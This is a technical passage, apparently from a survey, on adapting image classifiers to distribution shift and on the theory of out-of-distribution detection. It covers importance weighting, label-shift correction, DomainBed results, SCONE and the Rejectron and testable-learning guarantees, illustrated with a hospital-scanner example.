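When a monitor shows that a shift is harming the classifier, the hospital can stop using the classifier or try to make it work on the new inputs. Making it work is possible only if one of its labels is still right for the scan, as it is under covariate shift and label shift. Under semantic shift, none of the labels is right, so the only useful response is to flag the scan.

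### Importance weighting

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on inputs from p, the training distribution. After a shift, what matters is the average loss on inputs from w, the distribution of recent inputs. If P(y | x) is the same for both, the two are related by the density ratio:

E_w[ℓ(x, y)] = E_p[ (w(x)/p(x)) ℓ(x, y) ]

Importance weighting corrects for a shift in the inputs by multiplying each training loss by the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were in the training data. Lipton and colleagues trace the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Estimating the ratio requires enough recent inputs, but they don't need labels.

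For example, if a tenth of the training scans and half of the recent scans come from the new scanner, each new-scanner scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each old-scanner scan gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The table compares two possible classifiers.

| Classifier | Error, old scanner | Error, new scanner | Average, training mix | Average, recent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
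| B | 5% | 8% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

Unweighted training selects A, but the weighted training average equals the last column, so weighted training selects B. The weights matter here because the hospital has to trade performance on one scanner against performance on the other. Weighting would change little for a network flexible enough to do its best on both at once, because that network would minimise either average.

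Weighting also makes training noisier. With 1,000 training scans, the weights above give averages about as variable as those from 360 equally weighted scans. If only 1% of the training scans came from the new scanner, that number would fall to about 40. Lipton and colleagues note that an unweighted classifier, though biased, may be preferable to a weighted one with such high variance. If no training scan came from the new scanner, weighting cannot make up for the missing examples. Importance weighting therefore requires training data that covers every kind of input the system will receive.

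### Correcting for label shift

The confusion-matrix equation behind black-box shift detection also gives the new disease frequencies. Take again the classifier that predicts pneumonia for 90% of pneumonia scans and 10% of the others, and suppose it now predicts pneumonia for 36.7% of recent scans. If a is the new frequency of pneumonia and b that of everything else, then

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.367
0.1a + 0.9b = 0.633

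Inverting the confusion matrix gives a = (0.9 × 0.367 − 0.1 × 0.633)/0.8 = 0.33, and b = 0.67. If pneumonia made up a tenth of the training scans, pneumonia scans get a weight of 0.33/0.1 = 3.3 and the other scans get 0.67/0.9 = 0.74. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these weights.

If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the hospital can instead multiply each one by the weight of its class and rescale them to add up to one, without any new labels. For a faint shadow, the probability of pneumonia might then rise from 30% to 0.3 × 3.33/(0.3 × 3.33 + 0.7 × 0.74), or 66%, which changes the diagnosis.

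A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 100 recent scans, the estimated pneumonia rate above has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, ignoring errors in the confusion matrix itself. If the classifier predicted pneumonia for 60% of pneumonia scans and 40% of the others, the standard error would be 25 points, and matching the better classifier's precision would take about 17 times as many scans. The equations can also give a negative rate, such as −2.5% if the better classifier predicts pneumonia for only 8% of a batch. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, and they skip the correction if the confusion matrix is too close to non-invertible.

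A rare disease can cause that problem if it is never the classifier's top label, because its row in the matrix is then all zeros. One remedy is a soft confusion matrix (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, 2020), which averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top labels. Another is to merge the rare disease with a similar one. Lipton and colleagues also suggest correcting the classifier only after a test has detected a shift, because errors in the estimated weights could otherwise harm a classifier that was working well.

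Assuming the wrong kind of shift can lead to wrong predictions. In Lipton and colleagues' example, the only information about each patient is whether they have a cough. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises, but a method that assumes covariate shift keeps it fixed and so underestimates pneumonia. To check the label-shift assumption, Lipton and colleagues propose using MMD to test whether the training inputs, after weighting, match the recent inputs. If the inputs still differ, something other than the disease frequencies has changed.

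Ghassemi and Fazl-Ersi (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Trends, Applications and Challenges In Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a rule of thumb from earlier work that label shift is the natural model when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label. They add that neither model is likely to hold exactly for collected images. For example, if a hospital starts using a new scanner during a winter when disease is more common, both the appearance of its images and the proportion of patients with each diagnosis change.

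### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Covariate shift assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner can achieve with labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new distribution. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains their results, covariate shift alone isn't enough, and two further conditions are necessary: the old and new inputs must look alike to the family of classifiers under consideration, and some single classifier in that family must do well on both. Without the second condition, the learner's error can exceed one half.

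For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 100, with even numbers in the training data and odd numbers after deployment. The correct label is "positive" for even numbers above 50 and odd numbers below 50. This rule never changes, so the shift is a covariate shift. If the classifiers can only split the line at a threshold, each one labels nearly the same share of even and odd numbers as positive, so none of them can separate the two sets. But the threshold that labels every even number correctly gets every odd number wrong, and no threshold does well on both.

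The other condition fails if scans from the new scanner look nothing like the old ones. A network that is right about both may exist, but there is no way to tell from the training data which network that is, because many others are right only about the old scans. This problem can be detected with unlabelled recent scans, but checking whether a single classifier does well on both sets requires the missing labels.

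Even when adaptation is possible, it may take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some of the settings they study, most of that sample can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are much easier to collect.

### Training on several environments

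If the hospital has no scans from the scanner it will buy next, it can collect labelled scans from several existing scanners or other hospitals. Researchers call each source a domain or environment, and training on several of them to do well on an unseen one is called domain generalisation. The simplest approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and trains as usual. Specialised methods use the environment labels to look for something that stays constant across environments.

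Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average:

minimise over classifiers f: max_g R_g(f)

where R_g is the risk in group g. In practice, it gives more weight during training to the groups with larger errors. In the two-scanner example, it chooses B, whose worst error is 8%, over A, whose worst is 20%. Unlike importance weighting, it does so without knowing how common each scanner will be. B's error can't exceed 8% under any mix of the two scanners, but a third scanner could produce errors of any size.

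Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to remove cues that happen to predict the label in the training environments. It trains a feature extractor φ and a linear classifier v to solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(v ∘ φ)
subject to: in every environment e, no other linear classifier on φ has a lower risk than v

Two hospitals might scan very ill patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. The mark agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time in one hospital and 80% in the other, while a shadow in the lung agrees 75% of the time in both. A classifier trained on the pooled data relies mainly on the mark, because it is the better predictor. But the mark justifies 90% confidence in one hospital and 80% in the other, so features that include it violate the constraint, while the shadow alone satisfies it. In a third hospital, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis only 10% of the time,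 a classifier based on the shadow is still right 75% of the time. If the mark agreed 90% of the time in both training hospitals, nothing in the data would show that it was unreliable.

A third group of methods trains the network to produce the same distribution of features in every environment. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances, and another method matches their whole distributions by minimising MMD. Both can do harm if one hospital has a higher rate of pneumonia than another, because the two hospitals' feature distributions should then differ.

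### How specialised training compares with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common framework for testing these methods. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets using 45,900 trained networks, each tested on a domain held out from training. One dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes.

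Every method has settings to tune. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them: by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain in turn when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on the test domain itself, which isn't possible in practice because developers have no data from that domain. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the unseen domains for five of the nine algorithms.

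| Method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned by leaving one domain out | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD matching | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no algorithm beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Its ERM also beat the best earlier results on four standard datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. The paper suggests that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning may explain these gains, and acknowledges that some specialised methods might also improve with the same treatment.

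The averages hide the results on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label, but differently in each domain, much like the mark left by the portable scanner. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they tuned on the training domains, both reached about 52%. A network that uses colour scores well on held-out data from the training domains, so tuning on that data probably undoes what IRM is meant to achieve.

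DomainBed is still the reference point, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites its result as the motivation for a similar benchmark of models that combine several kinds of data. Newer specialised methods do report gains. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) uses a diffusion model's features to infer domains without labels, and reports an average of 66.3% on five DomainBed datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 63.8% on the five datasets that don't use MNIST digits, though results from separate studies are only loosely comparable. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) claims to improve on the previous best by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

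Better ordinary training has helped at least as much. According to *What's in a Latent?*, ERM++, an improved training recipe, beats standard ERM by 4.2 points on PACS and 3.7 on TerraIncognita. Pretraining has helped even more. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained on the pooled data, using features from a large CLIP model, reached 98.6% on PACS, equal to the best specialised method in the comparison. Giving the classifier each image's domain added 1.4 points with a small DINOv2 model but only 0.2 with a large one.

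These high scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. CLIP's training data came from the web and surely included many sketches and cartoons, so those domains are hardly new to it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly for this reason, and finds that the benchmarks' domains are not well separated. A new type of medical scanner might be a harder test, since a general-purpose model is less likely to have seen anything like it.

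### Adapting at test time

A classifier can also adapt to the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment, which is called test-time adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this promising because nobody can check in advance whether a method's assumption about the test domain holds.

One simple form changes only how the network normalises its features. Many networks subtract a feature's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation. If the new scanner's brighter images raise a feature's mean from 0 to 2, recomputing the mean on recent scans removes the offset. Another form updates some of the network's parameters to make its predictions on recent inputs more confident, on the assumption that most of those predictions are already right.

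Both methods can fail when the shift is of another kind. In a winter with more pneumonia cases, a feature that responds to pneumonia has a higher mean, and subtracting the new mean would hide some of the evidence of disease. If the batch includes a new disease, training for confidence makes the network more certain of its wrong labels, which also makes MSP a less reliable warning.

### The conflict with detection

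A classifier can't be used to detect a shift that leaves its features unchanged. If a network computes the same features for a scan whichever of two scanners took it, any score based on those features will have the same distribution for both scanners. Li and colleagues point out that engineers often build in this insensitivity deliberately. Convolutional networks, for example, are designed to respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, so using their predictions to detect covariate shift works against that design.

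Ignoring the scanner helps a hospital that only wants to detect new diseases, because it prevents false alarms. But the same training may remove information needed for detection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features. If engineers randomly vary the brightness of training scans, the classifier learns to ignore brightness and may miss a new disease that mainly makes the lungs look brighter.

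Training for detection can also reduce generalisation. Li and colleagues measured a loss of over 10% in accuracy under covariate shift after outlier exposure. They tested on two other collections with CIFAR-10's classes (STL-10 and CINIC-10) and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption.

The choice of outliers may explain some of the loss. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the outlier set all contain pictures from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about pictures from that source. This wouldn't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

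### Training for both

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) tried to train one network to classify covariate-shifted inputs and reject new classes. Their method, SCONE, modifies WOODS, whose objective rewards flagging both covariate-shifted inputs and new classes in the unlabelled mixture.

SCONE adds a safety margin around the ID data. For logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the energy is

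E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

It is low when at least one logit is high, and the detector flags an input if its energy is above zero. SCONE trains the network to solve

minimise the share of unlabelled inputs with E(x) ≤ 0,
subject to: at most a share α of labelled ID inputs have E(x) ≥ η,
and the classifier's error on labelled ID inputs is at most τ

The margin η is negative, and setting it to zero reduces the method to WOODS. To push an ordinary photograph's energy far below zero, the network must give the photograph's correct label a large logit. If the network's outputs change smoothly, a slightly noisy copy will also have a large logit for that label, so the classifier labels it correctly and the detector accepts it.

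Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes, but their proof fixes the logits at f/2 and −f/2. This keeps the energy at or below −log 2, so the detector accepts every input, including those from new classes. The theorem supports the claim about accuracy but does not show whether SCONE can still reject a new class.

In the main experiment, CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the same photographs with added noise are the covariate-shifted data, and SVHN house numbers are the new class. The first four rows of the table use only labelled CIFAR-10 data. The last three also use an unlabelled mixture of 50% noisy photographs, 10% house numbers and 40% ordinary photographs. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. All figures are percentages.

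| Method | Accuracy, noisy photographs | Accuracy, clean photographs | FPR95, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 75.1 | 94.8 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary training, energy score | 75.1 | 94.8 | 35.6 |
| Mixup, energy score | 79.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| IRM, energy score | 77.9 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 37.6 | 94.7 | 0.8 |
| WOODS | 52.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 |
| SCONE | 84.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 |

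Mixup and IRM improved accuracy on noisy photographs but made detection worse. Outlier exposure and WOODS detected nearly every house number but misclassified many more of the noisy photographs. SCONE classified the noisy photographs best and still detected most house numbers, although its FPR95 was five times that of WOODS. The margin η controls this trade-off. At η = −2, accuracy on noisy photographs was 58.5% and FPR95 was 3.2%. Lowering η from the table's −10 to −20 raised FPR95 to 19.0% without improving accuracy.

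SCONE's detection is less impressive on other data. With scenery images from Places365 as the new class, its FPR95 was 37.6%, compared with 40.1% for the energy score after ordinary training. With cropped images from LSUN, another scenery collection, SCONE did slightly worse than that baseline (10.2% against 8.3%), even though its unlabelled mixture contained images of the kind it had to detect.

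The improvement in accuracy also depends on the mixture. SCONE's accuracy on noisy photographs was 76.5% when Bai and colleagues left them out of the mixture, hardly better than ordinary training, and 78.3% when they made up a tenth of it. A hospital would therefore need many unlabelled scans from its new scanner before SCONE could help much. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from WOODS's 44.5% to 65.3%, but FPR95 also rose, from 10.5% to 27.1%. Bai and colleagues don't report ordinary training there, so it isn't clear how much of the 21-point gain only recovers accuracy lost by using WOODS.

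Using separate networks for the two tasks can also reduce the conflict. The hospital could keep a classifier that ignores the scanner and use another network to detect changes, like the separate encoders in Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography tests. The second network would still have to distinguish a new scanner from a new disease, which requires some labels or an assumption about how the two differ.

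## What can be guaranteed when the shift is unknown

Every detector described so far relies on some assumption about the OOD inputs, and good results on a few test datasets can't show how it will handle an untested shift. Learning theorists study which assumptions are enough to prove that a detector works for every shift those assumptions allow. No such proof is possible for a detector that learns only from ID data and makes no assumptions.

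### What it means for detection to be learnable

An ordinary classification problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best classifier in a chosen family, whatever the distribution of the data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when the same is true of OOD detection. The algorithm trains on labelled ID data alone and then faces a mixture in which a share π of the inputs is OOD. The risk of a classifier h on this mixture is

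R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

where R_in(h) is its error rate on ID inputs, counting false alarms, and R_out(h) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions if one algorithm approaches the lowest risk in the family for every pair in the collection and every π, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the pair.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

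min R(h) = (1 − π) min R_in(h) + π min R_out(h)

The two minima on the right may come from different classifiers, so the condition requires a single classifier that does nearly as well as possible on both kinds of input.

Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions usually breaks this condition. Suppose a detector only has to separate ordinary scans from scans of a new disease. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right side is zero. Now suppose 20% of ordinary scans and 50% of new-disease scans show the same hazy patch and are otherwise identical, while all other scans are easy to tell apart. Accepting hazy scans then gives a risk of 0.5π and rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − π), both of which are above zero when both kinds of scan occur.

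If the new disease makes up 10% of scans, accepting the hazy ones is better (0.05 against 0.18). If it makes up half, rejecting them is better (0.10 against 0.25). ID data contain no information about π, the new disease's share of scans, so the hospital can't know which to do, even if it knows exactly what the disease looks like. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if π is known.

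Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on π. The best ranking depends on q(x)/p(x), so two possible OOD distributions can require opposite rankings of the same two inputs. An algorithm trained only on ID data can't produce the best ranking for both.

### A small impossible case

Detection can be impossible even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Suppose scans come in 100 distinct patterns. Ordinary patients produce 99 of them equally often, and a new disease always produces the remaining one. The hospital knows all this except which pattern belongs to the disease.

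After 49 training scans, at least 51 patterns are still unseen, and all but one of them are ordinary. A detector that accepts unseen patterns misses every case of the new disease, while one that rejects them flags at least 50 of the 99 ordinary patterns, or about half of all ordinary scans. Accepting only some of them reduces one error but increases the other, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the disease's pattern from the other unseen ones.

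With 1,000 scans, the hospital would almost certainly have seen all 99 ordinary patterns and could reject the last one. But if there were a million patterns, 1,000 scans would hardly help. No sample size is enough for every possible number of patterns, so detection isn't learnable in Fang and colleagues' sense.

Garov and Chaudhuri, whose proof this example adapts, call that sense uniform learnability. They also study non-uniform learnability, in which the required sample size may depend on the unknown distribution. The hospital could accept only patterns it has already seen, check what fraction of fresh ordinary scans it would flag, and keep collecting scans until that fraction is low enough. This works for any finite number of patterns, but the hospital can't know in advance how many scans it will need.

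Even this fails when inputs vary continuously. Suppose ordinary scans can have any brightness from 0 to 1 except in a tiny gap, and scans of the new disease all have the same brightness, inside that gap. Ordinary scans almost never repeat an exact value, so a useful detector must accept values between those it has seen, and any of these could be the disease's brightness. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π) for all disjoint distributions, however much data it collects. If 10% of inputs are OOD (π = 0.1), this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives a risk of 10%.

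Restricting the detector to a simple family isn't enough to make detection learnable. The usual measure of a family's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary two-label learning, and Fang and colleagues conjectured that it would be enough for detection if the family also contained a detector that was nearly the best on both ID and OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family of VC dimension 1, in which each detector rejects a single value.

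### What each assumption buys

Fang and colleagues found several restricted settings in which detection is learnable. In one, the set of possible inputs is finite and ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. For fully connected neural networks, they prove that the input set must be finite if non-overlap is the only other assumption. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result gives no useful estimate of how many samples are needed.

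Another setting limits how concentrated OOD inputs can be. It requires an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs to have a density between 1/b and b over a bounded region, for some constant b, and some classifier in the family to make no errors. Where p(x) is zero, q(x) then lies between 2/b and 2b, so the new disease can't be concentrated at one exact brightness. This density condition is a looser version of the flat OOD density that Bishop's rule assumes.

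A third setting allows only a finite number of ID distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if each ID distribution has a single classifier that is nearly optimal both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

Garov and Chaudhuri's results show what further assumptions add when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. In the table, an ID region is bounded if its diameter is below a known limit.

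| Added assumption | Sample size fixed in advance | Sample size may depend on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| ID and OOD inputs more than a known distance τ apart | Learnable if the ID region is bounded | Learnable |
| ID or OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Learnable if the ID region is bounded | Learnable |
| ID region is convex, two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
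| ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density, two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Learnable |

If ID and OOD inputs are more than a distance τ apart, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training input. It then never accepts an OOD input, and false alarms become rarer as training inputs fill the ID region. Nearest-neighbour scores work in much the same way.

Assuming a smooth density has a similar effect and doesn't require a gap. A smooth OOD density that is zero on the ID region must stay low just outside it, so accepting a small neighbourhood of each training input lets in few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth instead, it must be low near OOD inputs, so the detector can choose to accept only regions where it estimates the ID density to be high. This gives Bishop's rule a guarantee, though the degree of smoothness depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh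 would point out.

If the ID region is convex, the detector can accept the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. This fails if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on a circle, because the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points. Requiring the ID inputs to have a density rules this out.

The guarantees can require enormous samples. For the distance assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the ID region into M cubes small enough that one training input makes the detector accept its whole cube. In d dimensions, for a region of diameter up to R, the number of cubes is at most

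M = (2√d R/τ)^d

After N training inputs, the probability that more than a share ε of ID inputs raise false alarms is at most M exp(−εN/M). Training on N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ) inputs is therefore enough to keep this probability at most δ. With R = 10τ and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 155,000 inputs in two dimensions and about 10²¹ in ten.

These figures are upper bounds, but exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A ten-dimensional region 10τ wide has room for nearly ten million points more than τ apart, and each of them, like the scan patterns, could be ID or OOD. Real images might need far fewer if they vary in only a few directions. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results don't explain why detectors work as well as they do in practice. They suggest studying average rather than worst cases, or giving the detector a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

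### Abstaining with the help of test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, had already proved a guarantee for a learner that receives such a batch and may abstain. They call the training and test distributions P and Q, so the framework is known as PQ learning. In the notation used here, these are p and w. The learner gets labelled inputs from p and unlabelled inputs from w, and outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. It must keep the sum of two rates below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

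rejection rate on p = P_p(x is outside S)
error rate on w = P_w(x is in S and h(x) is wrong)

This must hold for any p and w, even if they don't overlap. The learner can't guarantee few rejections on w, since rejecting every test input may be correct. But its rejection rate on w exceeds its rate on p by at most the total variation distance between p and w, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs.

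The main assumption is that there are two possible labels, and that one rule from a known family correctly labels both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 that later receives scans of COVID-19 patients. The new disease fits this assumption if the labels are "normal" and "abnormal", but not if they are "clear", "pneumonia" and "lung cancer", because none of those is right.

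Their simplest example shows why the learner needs test inputs. Suppose each input is a number and the correct label is "abnormal" inside one unknown interval. If every training input is normal, the interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring training inputs. Without test inputs, a cautious learner would have to reject any input that falls in a gap, which is nearly every input. With them, it can reject just the inputs in gaps that contain more than k test inputs and predict "normal" elsewhere. The abnormal interval lies within one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

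### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled training inputs.
2. Find another classifier c in the family that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

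Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. With n training inputs, Rejectron labels each one as h does and repeats it n + 1 times, then adds each accepted test input once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is c, because disagreeing with h on one training input adds more errors than disagreeing on every test input can remove. Each round of Rejectron rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The Detectron uses nearly the same weighting to detect harmful shifts.

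The proof that few errors remain uses the correct labelling rule, which is always a candidate for c because it belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training inputs. If h accepted and mislabelled more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron could not stop.

Rejectron rejects few ID inputs because every c agrees with h on all the training inputs. It therefore never rejects a training input, and a standard generalisation argument shows that it also accepts most new inputs from p.

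With n training inputs, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

rejection rate on p ≤ ε*, error rate on w ≤ 2ε*
where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, 100,000 inputs of each kind give limits of about 10% on rejections and 20% on errors. With ten million of each, the limits fall to about 1.2% and 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some families, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data, while ordinary learning from error-free labels takes about twice as much.

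### How this avoids the impossibility

Suppose the hospital in the example with 100 patterns also has a batch of unlabelled test scans. If the disease makes up half of the batch, its pattern stands out, and the learner can reject that pattern and keep the others. If the disease is very rare, its pattern doesn't stand out, but errors on it hardly affect the total error. The learner also has to be able to abstain, because seeing many copies of an unfamiliar scan doesn't reveal its correct label.

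The guarantee therefore gives little protection against rare diseases. If one scan in a thousand shows the new disease, a classifier can label every such scan "normal" and still have an error rate of only 0.1%. The error rate also differs from selective risk because it is measured over all test inputs rather than just the accepted ones. If Rejectron accepts a tenth of the test inputs, an error rate of 2% means a fifth of its answers are wrong.

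Rejectron accepts scans from a new scanner if the classifiers that fit the training data all label them the same way, whereas WOODS tends to reject inputs merely because they are new. Rejectron's guarantee also holds even if an adversary chooses the test inputs after seeing h. For example, a spammer who finds one image that h misclassifies can send thousands of near-copies. Each looks ordinary on its own, but together they stand out from the training data.

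Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, then made two test sets. Half of each set was ordinary images, and the other half was capital letters in one set and near-copies of misclassified letters in the other. Their simplified method trains a second classifier to distinguish training from test images and rejects the images that look most like test images. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors on both sets.

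SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 77% on the set with copied mistakes. The copies make up half of that set, so the 77% may be the error rate on the copies alone.

The guarantees weaken when no classifier in the family is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η on both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8). With η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

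### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron assumes that the hospital can find the classifier with the fewest training errors, which may take impractically long even for simple families. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the computation easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set instead of individual inputs. The learner again gets labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and two conditions must hold with high probability:

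- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the test inputs follow the training distribution, it accepts.

The learner only has to detect shifts that could make its classifier fail, though it may reject after any shift, even a harmless one. Detecting every shift, as a perfect two-sample test would, can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

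One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. It rejects the test set if any moment up to a chosen degree is too far from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. For example, the average of (x − x²)² is E[x²] − 2E[x³] + E[x⁴]. If the relevant moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on training inputs also nearly agree on test inputs. The method applies to families whose classifiers each fit closely between two low-degree polynomials.

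A second method works for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Training data determine the boundary's angle to within a small error, so only inputs in a thin wedge around the boundary have uncertain labels. The learner counts the test inputs in the wedge and rejects the test set if there are too many. The test inputs can otherwise have any distribution.

Neither method assumes anything about the distribution of test inputs, but both need a strong assumption about training inputs. The table gives some of the running times, where d is now the number of input dimensions. O(·) hides constant factors, and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic ones.

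| Family | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Centred, equal variance in every direction, log-concave density | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any linear classifier, no label errors | Standard Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any linear classifier, label errors allowed | Standard Gaussian, or random strings of ±1 | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random strings of ±1 | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

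With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the hidden factors, the second row is about 40,000 steps and the third is about 10²⁰⁰. Some families are much harder to learn with this guarantee than without it. For convex regions with Gaussian training inputs, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, while Klivans and colleagues prove that learning in their model requires time exponential in d.

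When labels contain errors, the guaranteed error rate becomes O(λ) + ε, where λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any one classifier in the family achieves. No learner can avoid an error term of order λ. A small λ means that one classifier does well on both distributions, which is also a condition in domain adaptation.

### The distance to deep networks

Fang and colleagues' theorems apply to fully connected networks, but they mostly establish whether detection is possible as the amount of ID data grows without limit. Rejectron's guarantee covers any family with a finite VC dimension, which includes standard networks of a fixed size. But for a million scans and a network with a VC dimension of ten million, the formula gives an ε* of about 34, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

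The problem affects Rejectron's behavior as well as its bound. A network that can fit almost any labels can agree with h on every training scan and disagree on every test scan, including ordinary ones, so Rejectron could reject the whole batch. The Detectron accounts for this by comparing with held-out ID inputs, but that comparison doesn't limit the error on the inputs the hospital later accepts.

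Klivans and colleagues' methods could apply to the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are frozen, since that layer is a linear classifier of the features. The features would have to follow one of the distributions in the table, and a linear classifier on them would have to label both old and new scans correctly. If the network gives scans of a new disease the same features as clear scans, λ is large when the disease is common, and no test on the features can reveal it.

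## Why the methods are hard to compare

The families of OOD detection methods are designed to answer different questions, need different data and return different outputs, yet papers often rank them in a single table. The first row of the table below covers label uncertainty, the usual baseline.

| Family | Question | Extra data | Assumption about OOD inputs | Judges | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
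| Label uncertainty | Which ID label is right? | None | They leave the classifier unsure | One input | Score | None |
| Outlier exposure | Does the input look more like the outliers than the ID data? | Auxiliary outliers | They resemble the outliers | One input | Score | None |
| Generative scores | Is the input improbable or atypical for ID data? | None, or data for a second model | Varies with the score; for plain density, they are spread evenly | Usually one input | Score | None |
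| Selective classification | Is answering worth the risk? | Held-out ID labels, or the cost of errors and reviews | Usually that there are none | One input | Label or abstention | Limit on the error rate, for ID inputs |
| Shift tests | Has the distribution changed? | A reference sample and a recent batch | There are enough of them to change the statistic | Batch | p-value | Limit on false alarms |
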